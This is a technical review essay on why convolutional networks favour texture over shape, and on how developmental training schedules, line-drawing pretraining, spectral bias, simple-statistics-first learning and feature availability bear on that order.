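Infants start with blurred vision, and some researchers think the blur helps them learn to use the overall arrangement of what they see. Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 by training a network to recognise faces in images that gradually became sharper. The network learned to recognise faces over a wide range of blur, whereas one trained in the reverse order could recognise only blurred faces. Later groups did not find the same benefit for object recognition.

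Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, separated the order of the images from mere exposure to blur. They trained AlexNet for 60 epochs on 16 classes of object in four ways, with eight runs of each:

- sharp images only
- blurred images only
- half blurred and half sharp throughout
- strongly blurred images first, becoming sharper every ten epochs, with only sharp images in the last 20

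Training on blurred images alone raised shape bias the most, followed by the constant mixture and then the blur-to-sharp order. None of the three brought shape bias close to that of people or of a network trained on Stylized ImageNet. The blur-to-sharp network was hardly better at recognising blurred images than the network trained only on sharp ones, and changing the learning rate and extending the schedule to 120 epochs didn't help. The effect of its early training on blurred images had apparently faded, much as shape bias did in the fine-tuning experiment.

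Blur can have a larger effect if it is strong and continues throughout training. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight architectures on random mixtures of clear and blurred images. Weak, infrequent blur shifted the models' answers slightly towards shape in all 16 categories. The shift was much larger with strong blur, where four fifths of the images were blurred to some degree. The blur did not follow a developmental order, so that shift came from exposure alone.

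### A schedule modelled on human vision

Lu and colleagues went beyond blur in their 2025 developmental visual diet. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training images in three ways. Colour starts close to grey and gradually reaches full strength. Sharpness follows measured acuity $x$, which is 1 for normal adult vision (20/20). For an image 224 pixels wide, their formula sets the width of the blur to

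$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.3}{x}$$

pixels. A newborn's vision of roughly 20/600 gives a blur of 9 pixels, and adult vision a negligible 0.3.

The third change concerns contrast. A Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns of different widths and directions, and the program deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

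$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, $C_t$ is the contrast sensitivity at age $t$ months on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and a sensitivity near 0, the program removes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. Strong edges survive better than faint surface detail. As sensitivity increases, the threshold falls and the detail returns.

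Lu and colleagues chose three versions of the schedule by balancing shape bias against accuracy on a small dataset, then applied them unchanged to larger ones. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 categories:

| Training | Epochs to reach age 25 | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 34% | 63.0% |
| Fast schedule | 75 | 70% | 65.0% |
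| Medium schedule | 150 | 83% | 58.7% |
| Slow schedule | 300 | 90% | plotted only |

The fast schedule is the most surprising because it both doubled shape bias and raised accuracy. All three schedules also raised shape bias on ImageNet, and the medium one did so in eight other architectures. The shape biases are medians over the 16 categories, so they are not exactly comparable with the overall percentages in other papers. The comparison between networks is fairer because the ordinary network had the same flips, rotations, blur and colour changes as the others, and none of them trained on very small crops, which are known to favour texture.

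Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three changes to find out which mattered. Contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 85% for all three together in that experiment. Blur alone produced 41%, and blur with colour produced 44%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between contrast and blur is large. The difference is also consistent with the weak results of the earlier blur-first studies, which left contrast unchanged.

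Besides cue-conflict images, Lu and colleagues tested networks on pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as a forest or a market, together form the outline of an object. A ResNet-50 trained on the slow schedule named the hidden object in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary network and 14.3% for one trained on stylised images. Despite its high shape bias, the network trained on stylised images was therefore not much better than the ordinary one at finding large shapes. The test may favour the slow schedule, however, because hidden objects like these are often easier to see when the fine detail is removed.

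### Order or exposure?

A network on the developmental schedule sees many degraded images, which might produce the shape bias regardless of their order. To test this, Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the settings in the medium schedule and compared the results over three runs. The network with the natural order had a clearly higher shape bias from about epoch 10 onwards. It also gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers in the middle and later parts of training.

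This is good evidence that order matters, but it doesn't show exactly which part of the order is responsible, because the two networks also ended differently, one on clear images and the other on a mixture. If every network trained for 300 epochs, as the methods section says, the one on the fast schedule spent its last 225 epochs with practically adult vision. It still had a shape bias of 70%, even though clear images caused a shift back towards texture in the fine-tuning experiment.

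It isn't clear why shape bias persisted here but not in the networks of Islam and colleagues. The gradual transition and the absence of small crops may have helped. The low learning rate of 0.0001 could also have slowed any return to texture, although Yoshihara and colleagues used the same rate for their final 20 epochs and little of the benefit of blur remained. A simple test of how durable the shape bias is would be to fine-tune a network from the developmental schedule with standard small crops.

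Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tested the effect of order more cleanly. They trained networks on unlabelled video from a child's head camera. For one group, the images went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp over the first 30% of training. A second group got the same stages in shuffled order. The remaining 70% of training was the same for both groups. A third group had standard training throughout, without the other groups' extra objective of giving neighbouring video frames similar representations.

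| Method and network | In order | Shuffled | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 29.1% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 45.1% | 34.2% | 41.1% |
| DINO, transformer | 19.2% | 10.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO, ResNet | 24.0% | 21.7% | 19.3% |

The ordered networks scored higher than the shuffled ones in all four cases, so order early in training can still matter after a long period of identical training. But the ordered networks' advantage over standard training was small in two of the four cases, and the shuffled networks did worse than standard training in two. The test used only three of the 16 cue-conflict categories, and the standard errors over three runs were as large as 4.6 points.

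Cai and colleagues also measure shape bias in an unusual way. They count a network's shape answers as a share of all images to which *any* of the three compared networks gave a shape or texture answer. An image to which a network gave neither answer can therefore lower its score if another network gave one.

The results on plain silhouettes are more mixed. With DINO and a transformer, the ordered network classified 62.2% correctly and the standard one 51.1%. With SimCLR and a ResNet, the ordered network classified only 41.1% correctly, compared with 54.4% for standard training and 51.1% for the shuffled schedule. Yet this network had the highest shape score in the table. Cai and colleagues conclude that their schedule gives networks a strong preference for shape, but the silhouette results don't consistently support this.

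They also tested a reversed order and measured how well networks recognised objects in clean and damaged images. For the colour schedule, the error on damaged images, relative to a reference level, was 84.8% in the natural order, 87.3% when shuffled and 94.1% when reversed. The reversed network finished training on nearly grey images, so it was less prepared for colour photographs regardless of what it had learned earlier.

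### Line drawings before photographs

A more drastic way to put shape first is to remove surface detail from the images. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) converted photographs into line drawings and trained a ResNet-18 on the drawings, then on the original photographs, with the same class labels for both. They used STL-10, a small dataset with ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

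| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| Drawings only | 10.7% | 62.6% |
| Drawings, then photographs | 73.6% | 29.5% |
| Photographs, then drawings | 13.4% | 66.9% |

Training a network on drawings before photographs raised its accuracy on photographs by 4.8 points. The network also kept some of its ability to classify drawings, whereas a network trained in the opposite order lost nearly all its ability to classify photographs. Li, Liu and Lee take this asymmetry as a sign that features learned from drawings transfer better.

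Another reading of the table is that any first stage with the right labels may help with the second. Starting with photographs raised accuracy on *drawings* by 4.3 points, almost as much as starting with drawings raised accuracy on photographs. The asymmetry in what the networks forget could arise because photographs still contain edges, so a network that moves on to photographs can keep using its edge detectors. Training on drawings, which have no colour or fur, would do nothing to preserve the units that respond to those features.

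Another control started training on photographs repainted in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian and Picasso. This also improved accuracy, but less than drawings did, so the choice of first images seems to matter. However, the program that makes the drawings was trained partly to preserve what CLIP recognises in a photograph, so besides removing texture, the drawings may pass on some information about objects from CLIP.

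The evidence on shape bias is limited. On the seven cue-conflict categories that also occur in STL-10, the network that began with drawings gave a larger share of shape answers than the ordinary network. The paper plots the results by category but gives no overall figure. It also doesn't report shape bias for the painted styles or for the reverse order, so it can't show whether drawings increase shape bias more than any other first stage would.

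On ImageNet, Li, Liu and Lee trained a different network for 32 epochs on drawings and then 64 on photographs. Its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 67.9% for photographs alone. If the comparison network was trained for only the 64 epochs on photographs, the extra training could explain a difference this small. They write that training on both kinds of image at once gives the best performance, but their comparisons don't include a network trained that way, so they don't separate the benefit of seeing drawings first from the benefit of seeing them at all.

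## Explanations for the order of learning

Experiments with Navon letters showed that convolutional networks can learn large shapes in a few thousand updates, so a lack of ability can't explain why networks trained on photographs classify by texture early on. An explanation also has to account for why texture match on cue-conflict images fell after an early peak, and why the balance of units moved slowly from texture towards shape. Four lines of theory could help, though most try to explain in general why networks learn simple things first, and few of the experiments compared shape with texture.

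### Simple statistics before complex ones

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) proposes that networks first use the mean of each class, then the covariance of its pixels, and then higher-order statistics. The mean of a class is its average image. The covariance of two pixels measures whether they tend to be bright together, and higher-order statistics describe how three or more pixels vary together.

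They derive the order for a single neuron that separates two classes. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the mean images and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes, the neuron's weights point first along the difference between the means and later along a corrected version of it:

$$w \propto m_+ - m_- \qquad\text{then}\qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$$

The correction gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class vary a lot. Statistics of four inputs at a time improve the solution further only after that. The neuron's decision boundary stays a straight line, so the function it computes never becomes more complex, but it fits more and more of the structure in the data.

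For deep networks, the group replaced the training images with imitations and tested on the real CIFAR-10 photographs. If a network trained on imitations does as well as one trained on the real images, it can't yet be using anything the imitations lack. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Training images | What they preserve | Updates for which accuracy matched real training |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from a Gaussian distribution for each class | mean and covariance | about 50 |
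| Images from a generative adversarial network | also some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | more of that structure | about 2,000 |

Fifty updates cover about an eighth of one pass through CIFAR-10, and 2,000 cover about five of the 200 passes. A vision transformer learned in the same order, as did a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment, training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones throughout training. In one test, they changed the images of one class just enough to give them the mean and covariance of another. A network that relied only on those statistics would assign the images to the other class. One convolutional network, ConvNeXt V2, did so for more than 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images after 1,024 updates,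 or two to three passes through the data, when chance was 10%. By the end of training, networks often chose the other class at a rate below chance.

They motivate the order with a Taylor expansion of the expected loss. For a single pixel $x$ with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \tfrac{1}{6}L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

The factorials in the denominators shrink the later terms, so the loss should depend mostly on the mean and variance early in training. This isn't a proof, because training also changes the derivatives.

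### How much of a texture is a simple statistic?

The rise and fall that Belrose and colleagues found closely resembles the texture-match curve of Inception-ResNet v2. Their finding could explain that curve only if textures can be described by simpler statistics than outlines can.

Covariances between pairs of pixels tend to capture more of a texture than of a shape. A texture looks similar throughout, so the covariance of two of its pixels depends mainly on the distance and direction between them. For example, if stripes repeat every eight pixels, pixels eight apart tend to match and pixels four apart tend to differ. Covariances therefore capture a texture's coarseness, contrast and direction. They also capture an object's rough size and the directions of its longest edges, but much of an outline depends on which edges meet where, and that involves many pixels at once.

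Some patterns cannot be detected from pairs of pixels. Suppose each of three pixels is light or dark, and the number of dark pixels is always even in images of class A and odd in images of class B. In both classes, each pixel is dark half the time, and any two pixels match half the time. The two classes therefore have the same means and covariances, even though the three pixels together always identify the class.

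One problem with equating texture with simple statistics is that simple statistics can also capture shape. When Belrose and colleagues generated random images that matched only the means and covariances of real ones, the handwritten digits of MNIST were clearly recognisable. Digits are defined entirely by their shape, but they are centred and similar in size, so their outlines show up in the average image. Learning simple statistics first therefore favours texture only where objects vary in position and pose, as they do in ImageNet.

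The other problem is that natural textures are not that simple. The CIFAR-10 images generated in the same way looked nothing like their classes, so the networks were not using recognisable fur or feathers early on. Elephant skin in a cue-conflict image comes from Gram matrices, which are second-order statistics of a network's units, and those units are already complicated functions of the pixels. Refinetti and colleagues suggest building imitations from correlations between patches or between features, which would be a much better test of texture.

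Texture probably isn't the first thing image classifiers learn. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that training starts with an essentially linear classifier, which gives each pixel a fixed weight. It can use typical colours and where they tend to occur, but it can't detect stripes regardless of their position. If a zebra's stripes shift by the width of one stripe, light and dark swap places and the stripes' contribution to the score reverses.

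Timing is also a problem for the theory. If ImageNet training followed the same schedule, measured in updates, 2,000 updates would be less than half an epoch. The theory might then explain an early peak in texture answers, but it would hardly explain a unit count that keeps changing for dozens of epochs. ImageNet may well take longer, though. Refinetti and colleagues left ImageNet to future work because they would need a generative model for each of its 1,000 classes.

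### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit smooth functions before rapidly oscillating ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the higher-frequency waves had up to ten times the amplitude.

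The reason is easiest to see in a model whose output $f$ changes linearly with its weights, which is roughly true of very wide networks. Let $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the error on image $i$, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of training moves the weights by $-\eta\sum_j r_j \nabla f(x_j)$, where the gradients are with respect to the weights. That changes each error by

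$$\Delta r_i = -\eta \sum_j K_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j).$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. An entry is large if correcting the output for one image also moves the output for the other. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors that a step shrinks without changing its form. If we write the errors as a sum of these patterns, or modes, then the size $c_k$ of each mode after $t$ steps is

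$$c_k(t) = (1-\eta\lambda_k)^t\, c_k(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}\, c_k(0),$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the mode's eigenvalue. So every mode decays at its own rate, and modes with large eigenvalues disappear first. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove that the training of neural networks decomposes in this way.

Suppose two similar images, one of a dog and one of a fox, have target outputs 1 and 0. Let $K$ have 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and let $\eta$ be 0.5. One mode is the error that the two images share, with eigenvalue 1.8, and the other is the difference between their errors, with eigenvalue 0.2. Each step multiplies the shared error by 0.1 and the difference by 0.9.

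| Steps | Shared error left | Difference left | Output for dog | Output for fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | almost none | 35% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 22 | almost none | 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After one training step, the network gives nearly the same output for two similar images. It needs 22 steps to reduce the difference between their errors as much as one step reduced the error they share. This network first learns smooth, or low-frequency, functions, which give similar images similar outputs.

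The prediction for shape and texture depends on $K$. If two images with the same texture have more similar gradients than two images with the same outline, a texture-based rule has the larger eigenvalue and the network learns it first. One could check this by computing $K$ for cue-conflict images in an untrained network. In a trained ResNet-50, images with the same texture are far more similar than images with the same shape, but training may have produced that similarity.

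### Function frequency is not image frequency

The frequency in spectral bias is how fast a network's output changes as the image changes, which is not directly related to how fine the patterns in the image are. Spectral bias therefore doesn't mean that networks learn coarse image patterns before fine ones. That would put the outline of a large object before its fur, the reverse of the order the theory is supposed to explain.

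The frequency of a function can differ from the frequency of the image pattern it depends on. For example, one rule might measure how strongly an image contains a checkerboard of single pixels, the finest pattern possible. Its output rises steadily with the checkerboard's contrast, so it is a very smooth function of a high-frequency pattern. Another rule might depend only on average brightness, the coarsest property of an image, but output "cat" at 50% brightness, "dog" at 51%, "cat" at 52%, and so on. This rule is a high-frequency function of a low-frequency pattern, and spectral bias predicts that a network will learn it much later than the checkerboard rule.

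The same distinction applies to Rahaman and colleagues' experiment on MNIST. They added noise of the form $\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$ to the training targets, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the image's vector of pixel values. This noise is a wave across the space of all images, not a pattern within any single image. The network fitted low-frequency waves readily and high-frequency ones only late in training.

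The two kinds of frequency are still related in practice, because photographs vary most in their coarse patterns. In a linear model, the eigenvalue of a direction is proportional to how much the images vary along it, so coarse patterns have the largest eigenvalues. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 most readily learn functions of the low image frequencies that are common in photographs. If anything, this counts against an early preference for fine texture, although it would still favour colour and broad surface patterns.

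They also found that, during training, the learned function's frequency rose along straight paths between images of different classes and fell along those between images of the same class. A trained network therefore has sharp boundaries between classes and smooth regions inside them. Neither change shows whether the network places its boundaries by texture or by shape.

### What an untrained network already offers

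The tangent kernel at the start of training depends on the untrained network, so the features that network already encodes may help explain the order of learning. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained linear read-outs on untrained AlexNets and ResNet-50s, using artificial images of single objects that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Colour was the easiest to read out, followed by shape and then texture. AlexNet's last convolutional layer encoded colour perfectly.

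Networks trained on images in which two features predicted the label equally well came to encode colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as before training. Sometimes the more weakly encoded feature was harder to read out from the trained network than from an untrained one, although it predicted the label perfectly.

This casts some doubt on the idea that texture comes first because it is easier, since shape was easier in these images and took precedence over texture. However, the images may be a poor guide to photographs. Each had a single flat shape, such as a triangle, whereas a cat's outline changes with its pose. The textures covered only that shape, and colour varied independently, whereas real fur has a typical colour.

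The same experiments may help explain why texture declines. After networks were trained to name shapes while texture varied at random, texture was harder to read out from them than from an untrained network. The response to texture also fell in training on Stylized ImageNet, which creates much the same situation.

### How an easy feature holds back a harder one

Networks can prefer an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with lists of binary digits. The hard feature, which required combining several digits nonlinearly, matched the label 90% of the time. The networks already preferred an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, when it matched only 80% of the time. When they relied on the easy feature, nonlinear read-outs recovered the hard one little better than linear ones did, so it was largely missing from the representation,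 not just ignored by the final layer.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two equally common classes, shape always identifies the class, and texture does so with probability $q$. The network has already learned to use texture as well as possible, but gives shape no weight yet. Its probability for the correct class is then $q$ when texture is right and $1-q$ when it is wrong. With the usual classification loss, the push on the shape weight is the average shortfall in that probability:

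$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The push to learn shape is 0.5 before the network uses texture. It drops to 0.18 once the network uses texture that is right 90% of the time, and to about 0.02 if texture is right 99% of the time. Half of this remaining push comes from the few images where texture indicates the wrong class. The network would therefore learn shape slowly after texture, largely from these exceptions, and would learn it faster if texture were less predictive. This is consistent with the faster shift towards shape on stylised images.

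In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that this example combines. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it, for example because it is large, repeated or can be computed from the input in few steps. They trained networks on inputs built from two features, one of them amplified, and compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. The networks relied too much on the amplified feature, sometimes even when it was the less predictive one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

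For a very wide two-layer network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, their theory gives a simple rule. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 if

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2,$$

where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ grows with predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28 and 85% to 1.04. So the less predictive feature wins once it is about 24% stronger in the input. I would not put much weight on the 24%: the derivation approximates the kernel, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theory gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size. In a network without nonlinearities, it predicts no such bias.

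In images, a natural counterpart to amplification is how much of the picture a feature covers. When the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even if the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. The group also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and they classified birds on conflicting backgrounds better when the bird was larger or the background's colour was removed.

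*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* hypothesises that texture is highly available because it usually covers more of an image than an outline does, but it doesn't test texture itself. Tartaglini and colleagues came closer to testing this with white-background images, where shrinking the textured area shifted trained networks towards shape. When Park and colleagues overlaid textures on images, networks relied more on the texture than on the object, even when the texture was only weakly predictive.

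Availability and predictivity may be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects shortcuts to the tangent kernel's largest eigenvalues and measures availability in trained models. A shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased. On Waterbirds, the measure identified a shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label, but it can miss one that is learned more slowly when several shortcuts compete.

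### Early and simple features take up more variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied what happens after a network has learned both an easy feature and a hard one. They trained a small network to report the value of one input (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even (the hard feature). The network had a separate output for each feature, so it could not use one in place of the other, and it became perfectly accurate on both.

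They measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explains:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variation left after predicting the layer from feature } f}{\text{total variation in the layer}}$$

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in a network's representations and the hard one about 5%. Part of the gap came from the order of learning. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest arose largely because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over different intermediate patterns. When the researchers counted all of those patterns and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

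The variance due to the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, which it did almost immediately. The variance grew most while the network was learning the hard feature. Tracking variance over training is therefore a poor way to tell when a network learned something.

This matters for the unit count, because a correlation between paired images is a share of variance. Suppose texture $t$ and shape $s$ are each +1 or −1, independently, and two units have the values

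$$z_1 = 3t + s, \qquad z_2 = 3t - s.$$

Each unit has a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from texture and 1 from shape. Ignoring the side effects of how the pairs are made, the correlation is 0.9 for texture pairs and 0.1 for shape pairs. But $z_1 - z_2 = 2s$, so the next layer can recover shape exactly by subtracting one unit from the other. If training later doubled the shape term in both units, the shape correlation would rise to 4/13, or about 0.31, even though the network could already tell the shapes apart without error.

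The same problem affects any method that compares whole representations, including the nearest-neighbour comparisons and the tests of which of two images is more similar to a third. It also affects sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a representation and so favour whatever varies most. Trained read-outs are less affected because they can give a weak signal a large weight.

Features with low variance could still matter to the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the representation along each feature's direction and could reverse the network's answer for that feature alone. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. But variance can influence later learning. When they trained new classifiers on top of the network, with both features strongly and equally predictive of the new label, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

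### The result for shape in ResNets

Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks to name the colour, texture and shape of artificial objects. Ordinary convolutional networks learned colour fastest, and colour accounted for the most variance, as expected. ResNets also learned colour first and shape last, but shape soon overtook colour and ended up with the largest share of the variance.

In ResNets, the architecture used for most of the shape and texture measurements, the feature learned last took up the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that connections that skip layers may favour features spread over a large area, but adding such connections to their simpler networks did not produce a similar shift. When they put two irrelevant objects into each image and reduced every answer to two options, colour and texture again dominated in the ResNets. The extra objects seemed to matter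 more than the number of options.

Photographs are cluttered, so the version with extra objects is probably the better model of ImageNet. Its results would also fit the large texture share in an ImageNet ResNet-50. But a bias that reverses when two objects appear in the picture can't support a general rule that early features dominate.

### Which explanations have faced real images?

| Explanation | Evidence from photographs | Evidence on shape against texture |
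|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics first | CIFAR-10, throughout training | indirect, since the tests alter pixel statistics |
| Spectral bias | CIFAR-10, throughout training | indirect, since the tests add waves to the labels |
| Availability | Waterbirds, for backgrounds | artificial objects, where shape beat texture |
| Variance follows simplicity and learning order | ImageNet, for features in general | artificial objects, where the result depended on architecture and clutter |

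Fel and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, simple features appeared earlier in training than complex ones and tended to influence the finished network's decisions more. The simple features also reached the last layer largely through the skip connections, while the main layers built up the complex features step by step. But the simple features were mostly colours, lines and blurred regions, so the result doesn't establish that the network learns textures such as fur before shapes such as ears.

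The theories agree most about colour. They suggest that networks should learn it early because it is a simple statistic, an untrained network already encodes it, and a linear classifier can use it. Yet in Ritter and colleagues' study, Inception networks came to prefer shape over colour very early in training. The study mostly showed objects alone, which makes shape unusually easy to extract. Repeating the test with cluttered photographs, and with texture as a third option, would allow a direct comparison of the competing predictions.
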